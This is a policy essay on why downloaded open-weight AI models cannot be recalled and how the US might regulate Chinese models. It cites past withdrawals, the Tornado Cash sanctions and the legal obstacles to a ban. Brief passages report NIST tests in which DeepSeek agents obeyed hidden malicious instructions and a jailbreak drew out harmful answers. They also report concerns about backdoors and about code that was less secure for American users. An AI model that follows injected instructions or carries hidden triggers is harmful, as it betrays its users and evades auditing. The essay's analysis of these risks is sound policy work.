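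The licence gives Moonshot AI a little control over hosts too. Companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot AI could refuse to sign one, or China could tell it to refuse. But licence terms are hard to enforce against anyone determined to ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it.

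### How the hardware limit moves

The equipment needed to run a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, mainly because developers learn to put the same ability into smaller models. In December 2024 OpenAI's closed model o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In July 2025 the Korean company LG released the weights of EXAONE 4.0, which scored 74% with 32 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 16 GB, which fits on one gaming graphics card.

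These scores come from a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, which found in 2025 that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. If the pattern holds, a gaming card will be able to run a model comparable to Kimi K3 sometime in 2027.

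Prices for hosted models show the same trend. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Hardware gets cheaper much more slowly, by about 30% a year. At that rate, the cost of running Kimi K3 would fall from $64 an hour to about $22 in three years. A halt directed at hosts would therefore give a government some time, but its effect would shrink as more people became able to run an equivalent model at home.

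Open-weight models have also moved closer to the best closed ones. Since January 2026 they have lagged by an average of four months on Epoch AI's overall index of ability. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights less than seven weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model that the US government had stopped worldwide in June. In Moonshot AI's own test, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis had measured Fable 5 at 88.0. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Fable 5 led 70.0 to 67.5.

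Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, which may have lowered its scores, and neither test measures the ability to exploit software flaws, which is what worried the US government. But the two models' scores are close enough to show how much the choice to publish weights matters. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for everyone within hours, while Moonshot AI could not shut off downloaded copies of Kimi K3 even if the Chinese and US governments both asked it to.

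A downloaded copy loses some of its value over time. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open AI search systems, warns that if a developer stops publishing new versions, an organisation relying on its weights can reach a "dead end" when it wants changes that require the original training data and methods. A company whose competitors use newer models may then give up its copy without being ordered to. That may take a long time, though. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which analyses downloads from Hugging Face, found that American models stayed relatively popular long after release. Even after a better model appears, an old one that can help someone plan a cyberattack becomes less dangerous only if people fix the flaws it can find.

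### Three models that companies tried to withdraw

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan. People using a torrent download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. About two and a half weeks later, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program that helped people download the weights. It also sent a notice to Hugging Face that month.

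By then a programmer had already released llama.cpp, a program for running the model on a laptop. In early April the makers of Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, to avoid distributing Meta's file. Anyone with a copy of LLaMA could add these to Meta's weights to reconstruct Vicuna. Meta's notices affected how careful developers shared their work, but interest in the model kept growing. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for general download, and most people no longer had a reason to look for the leaked version.

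Microsoft acted much faster over WizardLM-2. Its researchers published the model on 15 April 2024 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. 404 Media reported at the time that people who had saved the files put them back on Hugging Face, which the licence allowed. Most of the model's eventual users first heard of it after Microsoft's researchers had withdrawn it. Commercial hosts began selling access to the largest published version, so people could use it without downloading anything.

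Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, had been public for much longer. The American company Runway published it on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted the page in August 2024 without explaining why. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until someone changed the link. Other users had already put copies on Hugging Face and elsewhere. The model has about a billion parameters, or roughly 2 GB at 16 bits, so a home computer with a modest graphics card can run it. The surviving copies are a serious matter because modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues.

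| Model | Time before withdrawal | Copies that survived | Did use fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | First notices about two and a half weeks after the leak | Torrents and private copies | No sign of a fall; new software and derivatives followed |
| WizardLM-2 | About a day | Re-uploads on Hugging Face; commercial hosts | No; most use came after the withdrawal |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About 22 months | Copies on Hugging Face and other sites; many derivatives | Unknown; no reliable count from before and after |

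People evidently needed only a single day to make lasting copies of WizardLM-2. But in all three withdrawals, no one threatened to prosecute people for keeping or running the models, and Microsoft and Runway removed only their own pages. A government could go further, for example by making it a crime to use a particular model. These cases provide little evidence about how many people would obey such a ban.

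### American sanctions on Tornado Cash

The United States tried something close to this with Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where cryptocurrency came from by pooling many people's deposits. Its core consists of small programs on the Ethereum network that its developers had made impossible for anyone, even themselves, to alter or delete. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions that made it illegal for Americans to use the service, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered money through it.

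The programs kept running, but GitHub immediately removed the project's code, the main website went offline, and companies that connect people to Ethereum blocked requests to Tornado Cash. Money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% over the next 30 days, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. That makes R in the earlier formula about 0.32 for that month, although this figure is based on money instead of people and a few large deposits can change it.

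The decline did not last. In the first half of 2024 users deposited nearly $2 billion, more than in the whole of 2023. The sanctions had deterred many law-abiding users, but in March 2024 another analysis company, Elliptic, reported that North Korean hackers, who were among the people the sanctions were meant to stop, had returned to the service.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign persons, and the court held that the unalterable programs were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

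It isn't obvious how the ruling would apply to AI. A company that stores a copy of Kimi K3 controls that copy and can delete it, whereas some programs on Ethereum can't be changed by anyone. So a court could order the company to stop using its copy without deciding who owns the others.

Legal threats might also have less lasting influence on AI users than on users of a mixer. A mixer conceals each deposit among others, so it works less well as people leave, whereas a downloaded model works equally well however many people use it. Chainalysis could measure the fall because every transaction on Ethereum is public. A government that banned a downloaded model would have no comparable way to tell whether people had stopped using it.

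### The case for limits before release

Because downloaded copies cannot be recalled, some researchers want governments or developers to decide who may have a model before anyone can download it. Toh and Jain propose three levels of access. Models for learning would stay open to everyone, and more capable ones for research might require registration. The most capable would be available only to vetted organisations, through services that check identities and keep records. Regulators or independent bodies would assign each model to a level.

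Their main argument is that a developer safety-tests one version of a model, but users can then make any number of altered versions that nobody tests. With a closed model, the company can at least detect when a customer tries to strip the safeguards, and then cut off that customer's access. Özcan and colleagues also propose several levels of openness, and would release advanced models only when credible evidence shows that developers can control the risks.

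It is hard to say what evidence would be enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Requiring developers to prove safety might prevent them from ever releasing a strong model, but if regulators had to prove danger instead, they might miss it and have no second chance.

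Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it tested the model by training it to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might. On a test of practical biology knowledge, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models, according to Zhang. But other open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well, so releasing gpt-oss-120b added little to what was already available. OpenAI also reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high risk, and it published the weights.

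Developers often make this comparison with existing models, which they call marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that it can mislead over time, because each release may add only a little risk while a long series adds a lot. A developer can always cite the previous release to argue that the next one changes nothing.

Staged release is a less drastic limit. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, released GLM-5.3. Citing the danger of misuse, it first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then opened access more widely, including through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While the weights are private, a halt order can work as it does on a closed model, so a government that wants to stop an open-weight model has a far better chance before the weights are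 published than a day afterward.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that attackers have less to recover. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. It seems to work best for whole scientific fields, such as parts of biology. Casper and colleagues note that it is much less clear how to remove a model's ability to attack computers without also removing its ability to defend them. An attacker can still give the model the missing information later, for example by connecting it to a search tool.

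The most difficult objection to limits before release is that one country cannot impose them on everyone. Özcan and colleagues concede that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release. If the United States banned open release, Moonshot AI and Z.AI could continue releasing open models in China. Limits would also be a heavy loss for countries with no leading AI developers of their own. Hugging Face (2026) argues that governments can adapt open-weight models under their own laws and run them on domestic hardware, which makes them less dependent on foreign companies. The worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 gave governments a good reason to reduce that dependence.

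### The case for controlling computing hardware

Gomes argues that restricting models tends to move their use to places where nobody can monitor it. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation prohibited. He thinks governments should focus on the chips that run the models. A chip could produce a tamper-resistant record of what it was running (attestation) and limit large jobs that lacked such a record. An international body, partly modelled on the UN's nuclear agency, would oversee the system.

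A rule for data centres is much easier to enforce than a ban on the file, because millions of people can store Kimi K3 but far fewer places can run it at full speed. By one count that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with the necessary kind of chips, and the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance.

But chips can be smuggled too. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Gomes acknowledges that the many chips already in use would be a problem for his system, and that letting governments monitor what people compute would threaten civil liberties. Controls on data centres would not stop anyone from running a 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and small models are improving quickly. Extending the controls to gaming cards would require governments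 to supervise millions of home computers.

### The case for open release and preparation

Supporters of open release reply that society has to defend itself against misuse anyway, because criminals can steal weights, trick closed models or use the open-weight models that are already available. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, and hospitals can keep offline backups to recover from a cyberattack. These measures help whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker didn't use AI.

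Open weights can also help defenders. Tse and colleagues point out that a security team can adapt an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, without depending on a few closed providers. The customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 included defenders, who had no copy of their own to use instead.

It is uncertain whether defenders would gain more than attackers. Zhang notes that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything, and that early polling of experts suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most protective measures work against AI-assisted attacks. Preparation also takes years in places such as hospitals and power companies, which often run old software, while a new model can spread around the world in a day.

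There are far fewer options, however, for models that are already public. Limits before release come too late, and hardware controls can restrict only models too large to run on a private machine. The framework by Tse and colleagues advises developers to suspend the release of a model that crosses one of its thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a developer discovers the danger only after publishing the weights, the framework provides no way to recall the model and leaves the response to hosting platforms, other developers and the wider public.

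## Rules for domestic companies that run or use foreign models

A government can regulate companies on its territory, even though it can't erase weights that people have already downloaded. Most people who use a large open-weight model rely on a company to run it for them, and that company often has offices and customers in their country. In the United States, where many businesses have adopted Chinese models, politicians have argued since early 2025 about how far such regulation should go.

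### Why a model stays in use after an order against its developer

Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved American service providers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). If Alibaba had to stop serving Americans, they would lose access to Alibaba's chatbot and API, but Airbnb's agent could keep answering customers through those providers.

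Other companies have built their own models on Chinese weights. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to review documents, which it had previously done with Claude, and that the legal software company Harvey trained its Tenet model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. A lawyer can use Harvey without an account with Moonshot AI and may never have heard of the company.

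In June 2026, some American companies were paying DeepSeek directly and sending data through its platform, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026*. An order that stopped DeepSeek from selling to Americans would cut these customers off until they switched to an American host.

### What a government can require at home

| Rule | Who has to obey it | Who can still use the model |
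|---|---|---|
| Ban on official devices | Government staff | Everyone else, and the staff on their own devices |
| Procurement rule | Companies that sell to the government | Companies without government contracts |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that sell access to the model | Anyone with their own copy, and customers of foreign hosts |
| Entity List (US export blacklist) | Anyone who supplies American technology to the developer | Everyone |
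| Financial sanctions | Anyone under American law who would pay or deal with the developer | Probably anyone who needs nothing from the developer |
| Disclosure duty | Companies that use the model | Everyone, if they accept the publicity |
| Criminal ban on import or download | Everyone in the country | Nobody lawfully, though private use is hard to detect |

A government can ban a model from official devices by instructing its own staff. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the Department of War already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and that other agencies have blocked it internally (Cotton (2026)). But a ban that names only DeepSeek does not cover Alibaba's Qwen, and in September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

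The reach of a procurement rule depends on its wording. Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of IT to the federal government, and Cotton says the company is considering DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork, one of its AI products. A rule that barred Chinese models only from government work would let Microsoft sell agencies a version without DeepSeek and offer DeepSeek to everyone else. A rule that barred contractors from using or hosting Chinese models at all would force Microsoft to choose between DeepSeek and its federal contracts. Amazon and Google also sell to the government, so the broader rule could remove Chinese models from the biggest American clouds without formally banning them.

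If hosts were liable for any security breach involving a Chinese model, they might stop offering it or charge more for it. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, has warned that if the large cloud companies are frightened off, startups would move to "sketchier providers". The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes him as saying there is "a happy middle ground".

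The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company, but it doesn't ban the company's products. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has been on the list since 16 January 2025, according to Luong. The company released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that on Vercel, an American platform for software developers, the number of customers using the model grew about 80-fold in its first full week. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, also uses GLM-5.2. The listing may have made it harder for Z.ai to buy American chips, but Americans could still use the models it trained.

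Financial sanctions are stricter, because they can forbid Americans to pay a company or do business with it. Their effect on an open-weight model depends on whether its users need anything from the developer. GLM-5.2 has a permissive licence that requires no payment, so an American host can offer it without dealing with Z.ai. But Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot AI. In August 2026 Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to Nolan. Sanctions could make those agreements illegal, and the three companies could not lawfully sell access to K3 without them. A developer that starts charging for its weights therefore gives foreign governments more power over its model.

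### How many American businesses use Chinese models

Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts how many of its customers pay for model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including Chinese ones. Among customers that spent money on AI, 4.5% paid for these platforms in January 2026, 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July. In July, 43.5% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI.

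Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* calls the platform figure an imperfect proxy for use of Chinese models. The figure includes companies that use these platforms only for American models, and it excludes companies that run their own copies of Chinese models or buy a product that contains one, such as Harvey's.

The figures from the broker OpenRouter are far higher. According to Quartz, companies sent more than 30% of their tokens through it to Chinese models every week from 8 February to early July 2026, with a peak of 46%. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. In October 2026, the three most used models on the platform were all Chinese.

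OpenRouter is one marketplace, and its customers can easily switch to whatever is cheapest. Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. An OpenRouter analyst told reporters that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones. If Chinese models handle 40% of the tokens and cost 75% less than the rest, then for every 100 tokens customers spend 40 × 0.25 = 10 units on Chinese models and 60 × 1 = 60 on the others, so the Chinese share of spending is 10/70, or about 14%.

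### The claim that 80% of startups use them

Cotton wrote that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. His footnote leads to Luong's report for the US-China commission, which attributes the number to a "rough estimate" by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The partner was Martin Casado, whom The Economist quoted in August 2025 on startups seeking money from his firm. According to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*, the 80% applied only to startups using open-source models, and Casado later clarified that these were 20% to 30% of new applicants. That lowers the share to between 16% (0.8 × 0.2) and 24% (0.8 × 0.3) of companies pitching to a single investor. Luong and Cotton both left out the qualification.

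### The American debate from 2025 to 2026

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the harshest measure on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's app became famous. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which did not become law, would have banned the import of AI technology developed in China. Downloading DeepSeek's R1 model in the United States could arguably have counted as importing it. The bill's penalties came from export control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

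In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China proposed a narrower measure that would stop federal agencies and their contractors from buying Chinese models (Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*).

That year, Trump administration officials considered putting DeepSeek and other Chinese developers on the Entity List and publishing a security warning about Chinese models. They also drafted an executive order that would have made American companies liable for breaches involving Chinese models they hosted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. By the summer, the Commerce Department had drafted rules to keep these models out of domestic supply chains. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the efforts.

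Axios reported on 20 July 2026 that Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 that month and White House staff changes had strengthened supporters of restrictions on Chinese models. But a source close to the government described the effort to Axios as "slower and more durable" than a ban. Officials would use procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure to get American companies to drop the models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible if Chinese companies had stolen American technology by training their models on the answers of American ones. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and threatened countermeasures.

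On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter against broad restrictions on open models. More than 230 other companies and organisations joined them, Lawfare reports. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said three days later that the company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on what a model can do and how people might misuse it.

Cotton's letter followed on 29 July. He asked Lutnick to extend the existing bans on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to bar federal contractors across the government from using them. He also wanted tighter chip controls and support for American open models. He did not ask for a ban on the use of Chinese models by companies with no government business.

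In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support.

The same week, two House committees published the results of an investigation begun in April. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). An American retailer could still use Qwen under these proposals.

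No general ban on Chinese models had emerged by early December 2026. Reuters wrote in November that officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, but Z.ai has been on the Entity List since the last days of the Biden administration. There is no sign that the government has since listed or sanctioned DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI over their open models.

### Legal obstacles to a download ban

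American courts protect the right to receive information from abroad as well as the right to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. A criminal ban on downloading Chinese model weights would face the same objection, although no court has decided whether weights count as speech. They might not, because they are numbers that a computer runs and hardly anyone reads.

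Free speech law would not necessarily defeat a ban. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, applied a demanding free speech test to the law against TikTok and found that the government's national security reasons satisfied it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. But Congress had aimed the law at a Chinese company's control of an app, and that company, ByteDance, could have complied by selling TikTok. The developer of an open-weight model could not comply by selling control of the weights, because anyone may already copy them.

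A president can do less without Congress. Many American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The law does not let the president regulate the import or export of "any information or informational materials" (quoted in *Marland v. Trump*, a court case over TikTok), whatever the format. Its examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

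This exemption helped stop President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok downloads, in August 2020. A federal court suspended the ban, partly because the app's videos and messages were informational materials, according to *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023). Published weights also seem to fit the exemption's wording, since they are digital information. The government could argue that a model is closer to a machine than to a film, because people use it to do work. If a court rejected that argument, Congress could still pass a separate law, as it did with TikTok in 2024.

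Export rules are an even weaker basis for a ban, because a Chinese model is an import. They also exclude published software, and Gomes points out that any model counts as published once the public can get its weights and share them without restriction. When the Biden administration wrote the first export rule for model weights in January 2025, it exempted open-weight models (Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Commerce could therefore use these rules much more easily against Fable 5, whose weights were private, than against an American who posts a copy of GLM-5.2.

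Restrictions on hosts would probably be easier to defend. In June 2024 Commerce banned sales in the United States of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, under a power to keep risky foreign technology out of American supply chains, but it did not penalise people who kept using copies they already had. A similar rule could stop American companies from selling access to Qwen while leaving everyone free to download it. The power used against Kaspersky also comes from the 1977 law, so hosts could still invoke the exemption for information, but they would have to argue that the exemption covers a paid computing service.

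### Finding the model inside a product

Regulators are unlikely to detect a model that a company runs in its own data centre. Tom's Hardware notes that a company might also run the model through a foreign subsidiary, although cloud providers' customer checks and American export controls could hinder this.

Even users may not know whose model they are running. In August 2026, developers spent a weekend praising an anonymous model called Ox Alpha. Z.ai then confirmed that it had built the model and renamed it GLM-5.3-Flash. A developer trying to obey a ban on Z.ai's models could have unknowingly broken the ban that weekend.

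A rule for companies would also have to specify which derivatives it covers, as would an order to a model hub. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" Qwen, but it is unclear how much retraining would make a Chinese model Canadian. A rule that covered every derivative would also restrict models from friendly governments. Rio de Janeiro's city government has published a model built on Qwen, and Singapore's national model is built on it too.

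The House committees want companies to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI product. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record the source, version, licence and file hashes of every model they use.

Such a list is reliable only if suppliers accurately disclose which models their products are built on. If a small firm fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen, renames it and sells it to a bank, the bank will list the new name in good faith. An investigator with a court order could compare the weights with Qwen's, but a customer who sees only the product's answers would find it much harder to prove where the model came from.

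Large companies are easier to regulate because they have a lot to lose, and their employees, auditors and business partners may report them. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all gave the House committees information about their use of Chinese models. A three-person startup with a copy of Qwen on its own server attracts much less scrutiny.

### The security case for limits

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Despite warnings from Congress, American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committee argues that models will be harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt them, rename them and put them into other products. But it estimates that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing foreign technology such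 as Huawei's takes years, so a company may be able to drop Qwen more easily than a carrier could drop Huawei.

Chinese models may also be less secure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested how DeepSeek's models behaved as agents when an attacker hid malicious instructions in their work. The most secure DeepSeek model it tested was 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions. Using a common jailbreak, NIST also got a DeepSeek model to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic cautions that these results apply to the versions NIST tested, not to every Chinese or open-weight model.

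Cotton fears that Chinese developers have hidden backdoors in their weights, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. He cites research by the contractor Booz Allen, which found that Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user was American. He gives no example of a backdoor in a published Chinese model, but he is right that auditing gives only limited assurance, because a tester may never try the condition that triggers one.

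The committee reports that Z.ai's newest model can build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. It also says that someone used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026.

| Worry | Does running the model on American servers help? | Does barring American companies from using it help? |
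|---|---|---|
| Users' data reaches China | Yes | Yes |
| The model has hidden or ordinary security flaws | No | Yes, at the companies that obey |
| Businesses come to depend on Chinese developers | Partly, since their copies keep working | Yes |
| Criminals use the model to attack others | No | Hardly at all |

If Airbnb had stopped using Qwen, the people who attacked the South Korean banks would still have had their DeepSeek model. The evidence about cyberattacks is a strong reason to worry about the release of such weights and to improve defences, but it does little to justify regulating what American businesses use for customer service. The evidence about security flaws is a much better argument for rules on domestic companies, particularly banks, power companies and defence contractors, where a compromised agent could do serious damage.

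### The case from cost, competition and research

American companies that use Chinese models do so mostly because the models are cheap and good enough. DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is much more capable, so many customers would instead compare DeepSeek with a cheaper American model, but the saving can still be large. Coinbase's chief executive said that GLM-5.2 and Kimi had helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half, even as it used more tokens.

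Nearly 200 startups have objected that restrictions would raise their costs and strengthen the largest AI companies. David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended the Fable 5 directive, sided with the startups and accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A commentary in Fortune (2026) called a ban "a tariff on your own developers" and argued that the United States should publish better open models of its own.

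The companies in this argument have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers if cheap rivals disappeared, though Anthropic says it opposes a blanket ban. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and Microsoft was in talks to host Kimi K3. American open models include Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but the House committee itself concluded that none could compete at the price and performance businesses want. Until one can, companies that lost access to Chinese models would have to pay more or accept a weaker model.

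A ban would also take useful models away from researchers and security teams. The companies behind the July letter argue that downloadable models support research. Hugging Face says open models can outperform commercial ones at cyber defence, according to The Decoder. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a broad ban would leave American researchers with far fewer models to work with. Congress could exempt research, but it would then have to decide whether a startup testing Kimi K3 for a product was doing research.

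### Whether the Fable 5 directive drove users to open weights

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the US government made Chinese models more attractive when it had Fable 5 switched off for foreigners in June 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro published its Qwen-based model a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence, and that foreign governments and businesses learned from the shutdown that depending on American AI is risky.

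The companies may well have timed their announcements to exploit the shutdown, but they must have started work on the models long before it. Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since February, four months before the directive. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying for model-serving platforms rose by about 0.25 percentage points a month from January to June and by 0.3 points in July, so the directive produced no obvious jump. Anthropic gained more customers than any other AI company in July.

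But Ramp's figures come mainly from American businesses, and the argument applies most strongly abroad. A hospital in London that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, even if it still pays for an American one. Spending data would not show a backup that the hospital downloaded for free.
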